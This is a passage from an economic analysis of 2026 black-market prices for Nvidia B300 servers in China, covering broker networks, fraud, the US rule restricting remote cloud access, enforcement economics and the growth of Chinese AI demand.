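About a week later, The Washington Post reported offers of $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang, 2026) cites a price of $3 million given by the South China Morning Post in early December. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had been out of stock for some time and that buyers would have to settle for an H200, an H100 or even an A100.

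The dollar fell slightly against the yuan during these months, so the table uses 6.83 yuan to the dollar for April, 6.79 for June, 6.71 for August and 6.70 from September. These rates are based on conversions printed in the news reports.

| Date (2026) | Price in yuan | Price in dollars | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million | $0.81–1.02 million | Quotes, in stock | Caijing |
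| 24 June | over 8 million | over $1.18 million | Traders' estimates, DGX B300 | Financial Times, via Il Sole 24 Ore |
| 3 August | over 12 million | over $1.79 million | Quotes, in stock | Leiphone |
| Early August | 9.06 million | $1.35 million | Quote, delivery in 8–12 weeks | Caijing |
| 8 September | 10.3 million | $1.54 million | Contract, delivery in 4–8 weeks, tax included | Caijing |
| September | over 15 million | over $2.24 million | Quotes, in stock | Caijing |
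| 10 October | over 17 million | over $2.54 million | Quotes, in stock | Caijing |
| 7 November | about 18.8 million | $2.8 million | Black-market price, kind unclear | Udinmwen |
| 18 November | over 22 million | over $3.28 million | Reported sale price, in stock | Leiphone |
| Late November | about 20–23 million | $3–3.4 million | Sellers' offers in Shenzhen | The Washington Post, partly via Ferreira |
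| 3 December | about 20 million | $3 million | Quote, with resellers out of stock | South China Morning Post, via Fang |

At a US price of $550,000, the late November offers amount to a China premium of 445% to 518%, compared with 82% in April.

### Older and smaller Nvidia hardware

Other Nvidia products also became more expensive. The Financial Times found in June that the price of servers with A100 GPUs had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a graphics card popular with AI start-ups, had risen from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies were also modifying gaming cards to run AI models.

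The table compares these prices with each product's TPP, the measure of speed in the export rules. It assumes the A100 server has eight GPUs.

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | June price (yuan) | June price in dollars | Yuan per unit of TPP, earlier | Yuan per unit of TPP, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 200,000 | up to 600,000 | up to $88,000 | 5 | 15 |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 | up to 130,000 | up to $19,000 | 6 | 16 |
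| DGX B300 | 4 million | over 8 million | over $1.18 million | 9 | 18 |

Prices of the older and smaller products rose faster, but those products had started out cheaper for their speed. By June, buyers were paying roughly the same for a unit of computing power whichever product they chose. This is consistent with companies buying whatever else was available when they couldn't get a B300. The comparison is rough because TPP ignores memory and electricity use. The June prices for the A100 and the RTX 6000 Pro are also the highest that traders mentioned, so typical prices for those two probably rose less.

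### Why did some buyers pay a third less?

In August and September, traders quoted very different prices for the same machine. The lower quotes were forward prices, for a server that would arrive weeks later.

Li Ling, who works for a chip services company that also buys servers for Chinese clients, told Caijing in early August that a B300 server cost $1.35 million for delivery to Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks. Sellers with a server in stock wanted at least a third more. On 8 September Li shared a contract priced at 10.3 million yuan. At that time, a server in stock cost over 15 million yuan.

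With prices rising every week, a seller would normally want at least close to the current price for a server delivered in two months. The discount makes sense if the buyer might never receive the server. Officials in a third country could seize it on the way, or the seller could break the contract and sell it to someone else.

The September contract set a penalty of 5% for late delivery. If the seller resold the servers to another customer, the penalty was 30% of the contract price, plus a full refund with interest. Reselling would therefore pay once the price of a server in stock was more than 30% above the contract price:

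- 10.3 million yuan × 1.3 = 13.4 million yuan

Servers in stock already cost over 15 million yuan that month. A seller who had one could break the contract, pay the penalty and still make at least 1.6 million yuan more than by honouring it, before interest.

Zhou Zijie, a professional reseller, described the same calculation to Caijing. A seller agrees to a price of 7 million yuan, but the server is worth 13 million by the time it arrives. By breaking the contract and selling to someone else, the seller makes an extra 3.9 million, even after paying a 2.1 million penalty. Zhou claimed that all the B300 servers sold from stock had come from broken contracts like this. It is hard to believe that all of them did, but with that much to gain, many could have.

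Forward prices therefore understate what a B300 server was worth in Shenzhen. The price of a server in stock can also be misleading if the seller attaches conditions. Zhou once found an owner who would sell one server only if the buyer also signed a contract for eight more. At September prices, the buyer would have had to commit about 97 million yuan to get one server immediately.

### Brokers without servers

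Zhou had flown from Nanjing to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. On his third day he went to a hotel where the owners of some servers were supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby and on the street, and everyone he asked was a middleman like him. After more than two hours, three of the owners' employees turned up with beer and snacks. Zhou got their contact details and later ate with them several times, but never did business with them.

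Many of the middlemen were new to the trade. Caijing met or heard of people who had run restaurants and beauty salons, sold gold or mined bitcoin. Zhou had made money during the Covid-19 pandemic by reselling fabric for face masks. He spent almost two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal.

Zhou was working for another intermediary, a Mr Wang, who wanted to buy servers and resell them at a profit. Wang agreed to pay Zhou 5,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for each server he found. That is about 33,500 yuan, or 0.2% of a 15 million yuan price, so finders like Zhou add very little to the price. Resellers like Wang can add much more.

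The chains are long partly because sellers want to stay hidden. Zhang Yilin, another middleman, said that an owner cannot easily tell a real customer from a competitor or a curious onlooker, and worries that someone will report the sale. Each broker in between makes it harder to identify the owner, but also harder for the buyer to find out whether the server exists.

Some servers did exist. On 3 September Zhang visited three warehouses in Hong Kong with a customer and counted at least four B300 servers, eight with H100s and more than ten with H200s. The customer chose four AMD servers, which are also subject to US export controls. But Zhang's group could not pay the owner in dollars, because their bank account did not allow it. A mainland trading company took over the payment, customs declaration and transport in return for a share of the profit, and Zhang earned nothing.

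Zhang was also the middleman who had brought in two B300 servers from Japan. A friend had told him that they cost 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each, about a hundredth of their price in Shenzhen, and he found out the truth only by searching online and phoning the manufacturer.

### Bigger buyers

Large companies probably bought their servers in other ways. Li said suppliers using what he called "formal channels" accepted only orders of at least 128 B300 servers. At the September contract price, an order that size would cost about 1.3 billion yuan (nearly $200 million), more than any of the small brokers could pay.

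In June, Leiphone's *存储巨头上市估值冲万亿* reported that large technology companies were openly trying to buy thousands of B300 servers. In August, Leiphone described a company in eastern China that was reportedly seeking more than 10,000 and pressing some suppliers to serve it first and limit their sales to a rival. Ten thousand servers hold 80,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The company may have exaggerated its plans, or may have wanted some of the servers for data centres abroad.

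Leiphone did not report what these companies paid. A company ordering thousands of servers could normally expect a discount, but one in a hurry might pay extra to get them before a competitor. The Shenzhen prices are therefore a better guide to the market for one or a few servers than to what China's biggest internet companies paid per server.

### Fraud and legal risk

Some supposed sellers had no servers. Leiphone's source knew of at least three or four deals in which the seller asked the buyer for proof of funds and company documents in order to find out how much money important Chinese companies had and where they were installing computing power.

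Some buyers were also fake. One sent Zhou a screenshot of large bank transactions, but Wang's people found it was forged. Another claimed to represent a local fire protection association and stopped replying when Zhou asked for proof of funds. Real companies had wasted so much time on false offers that they no longer wanted to prove their funds first, but Wang refused to talk to anyone who didn't.

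Buyers also risked losing their payments. Zhang showed Caijing documents from a Hong Kong police case over an order for more than 8 million yuan of memory chips. The broker had emptied the account and gone abroad, and the buyer bore the loss. Buyers of smuggled servers could lose even more, and may be reluctant to go to the police because the purchase could get them into trouble. Caijing warned that people in the trade risked prosecution under both Chinese and American law, and Zhang, who had already been to prison for smuggling animals, was afraid of going back.

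The Washington Post ran into similar problems when it looked for B300 servers in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market. Sellers wanted a deposit before they would show the hardware, and the newspaper did not authenticate any of it. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) names the reporter as Joshua Yang and adds that one Shenzhen vendor claimed to sell Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians as well. Yang's visit is good evidence of what sellers were asking but weaker evidence that they had servers to deliver, especially since resellers told the South China Morning Post soon afterwards that they had none.

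### How does this affect the prices?

If the people outside Zhou's hotel had all advertised the same server, a reporter could have collected more than 40 quotes for one machine, and averaging them would not have helped much. If independent quotes typically miss the true price by 10%, the average of 16 would miss it by about 2.5% (10% ÷ √16), because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of quotes. But if all 16 brokers are repeating one owner's price, their average is no more reliable than a single quote.

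For the same reason, demand can look larger than it is. A company that wants one server may ask ten brokers, who each ask ten more, and a server owner who hears from many of these brokers may conclude that buyers are desperate and raise the price. When the company buys a server or gives up, all those inquiries disappear at once.

It is hard to tell whether the quotes are too high or too low overall. Brokers add margins and leave room for bargaining, which makes asking prices higher than sale prices. But a fraudster who only wants a deposit or a company's data has good reason to quote a low price. The few actual sales may also be a poor guide to the typical price, because a buyer who urgently needs a server will pay more than one who can wait.

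Rents offer a rough check on whether the prices make commercial sense. At the highest rent Reuters reported in April, 190,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 22 million yuan would take nearly ten years to earn back its price. Few investors would accept that, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two. Rents in China may have risen several times over by November, buyers may have needed the servers for their own AI models and had no other way to get them, or very few companies may have paid this much.

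### Which figures agree?

The late November price has the best support. A Chinese technology site, an American newspaper and a Hong Kong newspaper all reported prices between about 20 and 23 million yuan within about two weeks, and one of the three figures was for sales rather than quotes. The outlets' sources may still have overlapped, because traders in Shenzhen share prices in online groups.

Reuters and Caijing also roughly agree on April. Many news outlets published the June figure, including in an article by Thubron, but they were all repeating the Financial Times. The figure does fit well between the April and August prices. For August, September and October, each price for a server in stock comes from a single publication.

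Filings in Beijing provide a separate check on the brokers' quotes. Bloomberg saw the filings, which cover 32 Supermicro B300 servers that Moonshot AI had agreed to rent in August. They valued the servers at 350% more than the US price, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. That would make each server worth about 12 million yuan if the US price is $400,000, or almost 17 million if it is $550,000. Both figures are consistent with the quotes for a server in stock, which were over 12 million yuan in early August and over 15 million in September. However, Moonshot disputes the filings, and a company that uses servers to raise finance has a reason to value them highly.

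## What happened when the United States also restricted renting chips abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a B300 server at home could rent one abroad. US export controls governed where a chip went and who bought it, but not who used it afterwards. A company in Hangzhou could therefore pay a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand for remote access, running its own software on the data centre's chips over the internet.

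On 19 November the United States began requiring a licence for large rentals of this kind. Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300 GPUs that had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers. By early December, rents for the chip had fallen in the United States and risen in China.

### Why was renting legal?

BIS controls exports, and the chips in a Malaysian data centre do not move when a foreign customer logs in. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions came years before the first controls on AI chips but applied to those chips too.

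In November 2026, The Wall Street Journal described giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*).

A rented B300 had advantages over a smuggled one. The deal was legal, the owner could use Nvidia's repair service, and the customer did not have to spend $1 million on a machine that might never arrive. But Chinese law restricts sending some kinds of data abroad, and a chatbot's answers take slightly longer to arrive from another country. Renting abroad therefore suited training particularly well, because a short network delay does not matter there. Each company that rented abroad was one fewer bidder for a server in Shenzhen, so renting probably kept black-market prices lower than they would otherwise have been.

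Outsiders could not easily tell a rental business from a smuggling operation. Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A company with a real rental business has a good reason to order thousands of GPUs, and its supplier cannot easily check later that they are all still in its data centres.

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

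The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, in place since 2023, became less certain in May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement left unclear which parts of the rule still applied, including parts that had restated earlier BIS guidance. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the announcement as an opening for exports to these companies, and reports that it is unclear how many chips were exported this way in the following year.

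BIS closed the opening on Sunday 31 May 2026 by issuing guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or bar suppliers from servicing them. It also did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still rent a B300 server from a Malaysian company.

A sale to a Chinese-owned buyer inside the United States, by contrast, is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The company would need a licence only to send the servers out of the country. Nanos and colleagues believe that chips shipped onwards from the United States are the largest source of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, but they share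 most of their evidence only with paying subscribers.

### Nvidia's own limits

In early November, shortly before the government acted, Nvidia reportedly told its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business for customers from outside China. Downing describes a "non-Chinese quota" for cloud rentals, which suggests the 51% is a share of computing capacity, but Udinmwen describes it as a share of revenue.

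Whether the limit is based on capacity or revenue matters if Chinese customers pay more. In a data centre with 1,000 GPUs, a capacity limit would let Chinese customers use 490. If they paid 50% more per hour than everyone else, a revenue limit would let them use only about 390. One cloud provider expected the policy to "definitely hurt business".

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the following week amid the Megaspeed scandal. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, predicted on 12 November that restrictions would come much faster without him, because he had been their most powerful opponent. BIS released its rule four days later. Huang was back in the job by early December.

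Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean business site Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. If the halt covered every customer, it went further than the new rule, which still allows shipments to American companies in those countries.

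### What the November rule requires

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

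Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. This applies to data centres in any foreign country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence.

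"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the measure of chip speed in the export rules. One B300 GPU has a TPP of about 56,000, so the calculation is:

- 56,000 × 8 = 448,000 TPP for one server
- 12,000,000 ÷ 448,000 = 26.8 servers

A data centre can therefore provide these customers with at most 26 B300 servers without a licence. For the older H200, the limit is 94 servers. Twenty-six B300 servers draw less than 0.4 megawatts, a tiny amount compared with the giant sites in Malaysia. The limit is also much stricter than Nvidia's quota for large operators. In a data centre with 1,000 B300 servers, the quota would have let Chinese customers use capacity equal to up to 490 of them.

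The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the servers over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The other main part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption covers only this second requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers.

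The table applies the two requirements to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys one B300 server for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company installs B300 servers in Malaysia for European customers | No | US-headquartered company, with monthly reports |
| The same company rents 30 of those servers to a Chinese AI company | Yes | More than 12 million TPP |
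| A Japanese company in Japan rents 10 B300 servers to a Chinese AI company | No | Less than 12 million TPP |
| A Chinese company uses its own B300 servers in California | No | No export takes place |

BIS refuses by default to license B300 shipments to China, but it will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. A Chinese company may therefore get permission to rent chips that it cannot buy. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

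Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Under certain conditions, shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues.

Trade figures partly support singling out Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers traded by those two countries were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server and about the price of one with eight AI GPUs. They estimate that the suspicious trade, including many direct imports into China, was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,500 servers. The estimate could be too high, because SemiAnalysis sells data on this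 market and the customs category also includes ordinary servers. But if even half of the estimate is right, smuggling continued on a large scale during the crackdown.

### Thousands of B300s for sale

Data centre operators that had ordered chips for Chinese customers now had to get a licence or find other customers. Three people told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs were for sale, as Stan reported on 26 November. Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, and another of the three said the new rule had directly caused the surge, and one seller had told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. The two sources besides Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

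The offers covered "thousands" of individual B300 GPUs. Five thousand would fill 625 servers, which is small for a big American cloud company but more than eight times the number of B300 servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese smuggling case. The offers may not have led to sales. Duhamel runs a marketplace and benefits from publicity about large deals, but he is one of the few people in this trade to speak under his own name.

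Other operators kept their servers and looked for new tenants. Data centres in Asia tried to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rents dipped. An American company can train a model in Malaysia despite the distance, for the same reasons a Chinese company could.

### Why did rents rise in China and fall in the United States?

In the United States, the rent for a B300 GPU fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. In China it rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, according to Fang, who drew on the South China Morning Post.

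Before the rule, Chinese and American companies could bid for the same GPU in Johor, Malaysia. If rents in China rose far above those in Malaysia, Chinese customers could move their work to Malaysia, which limited the gap between the two rents. The rule largely removed that option, so the gap could grow wider.

Suppose data centres outside China have 1,000 B300s to rent and those in China have 200. Chinese companies want 500 at the going rate, so they rent the 200 at home and another 300 abroad. If a new rule shuts them out of the foreign data centres, those 300 GPUs sit idle, and their owners cut rents to attract other customers. In China, companies that want 500 GPUs now have to compete for 200, and rents rise until they want only 200.

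Smuggling can still narrow the gap. The rule may even have made smuggling more tempting, because a data centre operator with idle servers and a loan to repay has more reason to sell to a buyer who looks suspicious.

The rule did not cause all of the change in rents. The US fall is measured from October, several weeks before the announcement, and Fang attributes it to the relatively plentiful supply of chips in the United States. In China, some of the new renters had wanted to buy a server but could not get one. Rents there may rise further, because existing rentals abroad can continue until February and many Chinese companies probably have not yet had to bring their work home.

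### Can the rule be enforced?

A Chinese company can hide behind a chain of firms, just as smugglers do. It might rent through a company in Singapore that rents from another in Dubai, so that the data centre's operator never sees a Chinese name. BIS has tried to prevent this by restricting "indirect" access and requiring data-centre operators and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. An operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Proving what an operator knew is still difficult, especially in a country where BIS has few or no agents.

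The size limit leaves another way around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 26 B300 servers from each of several unconnected data centres. These servers would be nearly useless for training a large model, which needs fast links between all its GPUs, but they would work well for inference. Since one B300 server can hold up to six copies of DeepSeek-R1, 26 servers could hold about 150 copies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. This would fit BIS's main aim of making training harder, but Chinese companies could still earn money from American chips.

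The exemption for recommendation systems is hard to police too. GPUs used to recommend videos on a social network can also train a language model, and a data centre operator often cannot tell which a customer is doing.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, even though they could give Chinese companies the same computing power. American courts and investigators can reach a data centre in California much more easily than one in Johor. That could justify the exemption, but only if somebody checks what the tenants are doing.

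The law itself may also be disputed. Wiley's lawyers write that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely reversing it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which gives operators an argument if BIS tries to punish them for what they did before November. BIS considers the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not.

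### Who bears the cost?

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may only be delayed until companies get licences. Banks have also reportedly paused loans for related data centres, which could stop projects whose owners would eventually have found other customers.

The rule also affects companies with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian hospital group that wants its own B300 server now has to wait for BIS approval, while a nearby American competitor does not. Some buyers may decide that a Huawei server is less trouble. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests, and they doubt that politicians have thought through the consequences.

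Nvidia itself seems less exposed. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was still studying the controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. The fall in rents supports this view so far, because it would not ruin an owner who can find a tenant. A drop of 53 cents an hour per chip costs the owner of a fully rented B300 server about $3,100 a month, out of about $45,000.

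Another objection is strategic. Parekh argues that the US government had largely chosen the system of Malaysian data centres, and for good reasons. Chinese companies that rented there were paying for American technology instead of Huawei's, and their computing power was in countries where Washington had some influence. Now Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips.

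Lawler argues that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. If Washington wants to limit the computing power available for training Chinese AI models, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Johor or Shenzhen. Renting let Washington cut Chinese companies off later, but that mattered only if it was willing to do so.

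## How much of the price rise did the crackdown cause?

The crackdown was probably the main reason the price of a B300 server in China rose so fast in spring 2026, but its exact share is unknown. Of the 3 million yuan increase between late 2025 and April, roughly 0.4 million matches the rise in the US price. The other 2.6 million could come from lost smuggling routes, growing demand for computing power in China, the H200s that Chinese companies expected but did not get, or speculation. These causes strengthened one another, because extra demand raises the price much more when smugglers can't bring in more servers.

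### How does enforcement make an illegal good more expensive?

Much of the economic research on how enforcement affects black-market prices is about drugs. "Risks and Prices" (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) was the first systematic attempt to relate drug enforcement to drug prices. Caulkins and Reuter summarise its argument in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). Dealers are in business to make money, so they pass on the costs of enforcement, such as replacing seized drugs. They also want to be paid for risking prison, just as a deep-sea diver earns more than someone doing similar work on land.

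Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put this into a formula for the price at which smugglers in a competitive market just break even. It adds the costs of avoidance and punishment to the earlier calculation for lost shipments:

- price = (cost of the goods + cost of avoiding detection + chance of being caught × penalty) ÷ (1 − chance of being caught)

The penalty is the monetary value, per unit smuggled, that the smuggler puts on the punishment. For servers, the cost of avoiding detection includes front companies and detours. Li Ling, who buys servers for Chinese clients, told Caijing that a machine ordered through an Nvidia distributor has to be switched on in a third country before it travels to the mainland through somewhere like Hong Kong.

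Suppose that in late 2025 a smuggler paid $400,000 for a server and $50,000 to avoid detection, and counted the penalty as $630,000. With a 10% chance of being caught, the break-even price was:

- ($400,000 + $50,000 + 0.10 × $630,000) ÷ 0.90 = $570,000

That was the price in China at the time. By April the server cost the smuggler 10% more. If the chance of being caught had also risen to 31%, the break-even price was:

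- ($440,000 + $50,000 + 0.31 × $630,000) ÷ 0.69 = about $993,000

The penalty and the chances are invented, but the example shows that enforcement alone could have caused the whole increase if smugglers thought they were about three times as likely to be caught. One frightening prosecution might be enough to convince them of that, even if customs officers seized no more servers than before. Smugglers who aren't caught then make more money than they used to, because the higher price covers the risk of a penalty they didn't have to pay.

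Enforcement can also raise the price by reducing the number of servers that reach China. If manufacturers refuse dubious customers, buyers in China outbid each other for the few servers that still arrive, and anyone who can still get servers keeps the difference between price and cost. Caijing found that the big profits went to transit companies outside China, which obtain B300 servers through firms on Nvidia's "whitelist" of approved buyers. We would expect this if approved buyers were the bottleneck.

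In the long run, high profits attract new smugglers, and the price should fall back towards the break-even level. Caulkins and Reuter point out that a shock can push the price well away from that level within a few weeks or months. When a market is adjusting smoothly, people can predict next week's price. Sellers of B300 servers were changing their prices every week and later every day, so the market was probably still reacting to shocks.

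### How do servers differ from drugs?

More arrests have not always raised drug prices. Between 1985 and 2005, the price of cocaine in the United States fell by 75%, while a seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold, according to Caulkins and Reuter. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found that prohibition itself keeps drugs far more expensive than they would be in a legal market. They found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further, but they had few studies to go on, all with substantial problems.

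Tougher enforcement is more likely to work on servers than on cocaine. If the police destroy coca fields in one country, farmers in another can plant more, but every B300 GPU comes from Nvidia, which can tell its partners not to supply a suspicious customer. Losing a shipment also costs a server smuggler more relative to the sale price. Cocaine leaves Colombia at about 1% of its American retail price, so a trafficker can replace it cheaply. In late 2025 the US price of a B300 server was 70% or 88% of the Chinese price, depending on whether one uses the Financial Times or Reuters figure, so a smuggler who lost one server needed several successful sales to make up for it.

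Server buyers, however, have more alternatives than drug users, since they can wait, use older chips or rent servers abroad. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% rise in price. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for drugs, so a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 5%. Nobody has published an estimate for smuggled servers. Companies with alternatives should react more strongly to price than drug users do, but one with an AI model to train and plenty of investors' money may pay almost any price.

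### How fast was demand growing?

The Reuters report in The Standard cited a note by the investment bank Morgan Stanley as evidence of strong demand. Chinese models' share of global token use rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% in March 2026. The report described this as nearly tripling, but it is more than a sixfold increase. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, also reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level.

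Reuters did not explain how Morgan Stanley measured global use. The bank's figures are similar to OpenRouter's, so it probably relied on that service, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 10% in early January to 36% in late April, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI*. The magazine estimates that services of this kind handle less than 10% of the world's tokens, and OpenRouter's own share is much smaller. Dataconomy put OpenRouter's total at about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, while Chinese officials counted 140 trillion a day in China alone in March 2026.

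Other measures give very different results. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* counted visits to language models' websites and found that American models received about 93% of them in August 2025. Website visits mostly come from people using chatbots, while OpenRouter's customers are developers, whose programs can use millions of tokens without anyone opening a web page.

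A bigger problem is that OpenRouter's figures show who developed a model, which may have little to do with where it runs. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own servers. Dataconomy quotes an explanation that these models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", that is, in programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Only about 5% of OpenRouter's requests are in Chinese, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. *China AI System #4*, by the blogger leonliao, uses OpenRouter data to estimate that Chinese open models are used about three times as much outside China as inside it. If an American company runs Qwen on a server in Virginia, that use counts toward Morgan Stanley's 32% but doesn't raise demand for servers in Shenzhen.

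The growth figures from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba are more relevant, because a company that sells access to its own model needs chips to run it. But the increases were "up to" six or seven times, so some were probably smaller, and the companies can serve foreign customers from data centres abroad.

Chinese statistics are a better guide to demand in China. China National Radio's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026) reports that daily token use there rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. China's statistics bureau said the March figure was 40% higher than at the end of 2025. By the summer, daily use had passed 500 trillion, according to the headline of Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*.

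Demand for servers need not have grown as fast as token use. Better software and newer chips produce more tokens from the same amount of computing, and short answers from a small model need much less computing than long ones from a big model. National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reported that electricity use by China's internet data services in 2026 was just over 40% higher than in the same period of 2025, a large increase but far smaller than the growth in tokens.

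On the other hand, companies buy new servers to handle growth, so purchases can rise faster than use. If a company's computing needs grow by 10% in one quarter and 40% in the next, it has to buy more than four times as many servers in the second quarter as in the first.

### Could more servers have arrived despite the higher price?

Suppose the number of servers that Chinese companies want to buy equals *A* divided by the price, where *A* is the total amount they are willing to spend. If the price rises by 75%, as it did between late 2025 and April, the number of servers sold depends on what happened to *A*:

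- Demand unchanged: 1 ÷ 1.75 = 0.57, or 43% fewer servers
- Demand doubled: 2 ÷ 1.75 = 1.14, or 14% more servers

The price is the same in both cases, so it can't show how many servers got through. If demand grew by 40%, in line with the growth in China's token use between the end of 2025 and March, the number of servers fell by 20% (1.4 ÷ 1.75 = 0.8).

The formula assumes an elasticity of −1, which keeps total spending constant when only the price changes. The table shows how a 75% price rise changes the number of servers sold at other elasticities.

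| Elasticity of demand | Demand unchanged | Demand up 40% | Demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (like drugs) | −24% | +6% | +51% |
| −1 | −43% | −20% | +14% |
| −2 (buyers have good alternatives) | −67% | −54% | −35% |

The same problem affects the later prices. China's daily token use was about 100 trillion at the end of 2025, so it had grown fivefold when it passed 500 trillion. By early August, a server in stock cost about three times as much as in late 2025. If demand for servers had grown as fast as token use, about two-thirds more servers would have been sold at that price (5 ÷ 3 = 1.67). That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the black market could have grown even as prices tripled.

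### How much did world prices contribute?

AI companies bought so much memory in 2026 that its price rose around the world. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The table uses quarterly figures from the market research firm TrendForce, as reported by TrendForce itself and in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The increases after the first quarter are forecasts, and the one for the third quarter covers only server memory.

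| Quarter of 2026 | Increase in DRAM contract price | Price compared with the last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | 1.9–2.0 times |
| Second | 58–63% | 3.0–3.2 times |
| Third | 13–18% | 3.4–3.8 times |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 3.8–4.4 times |

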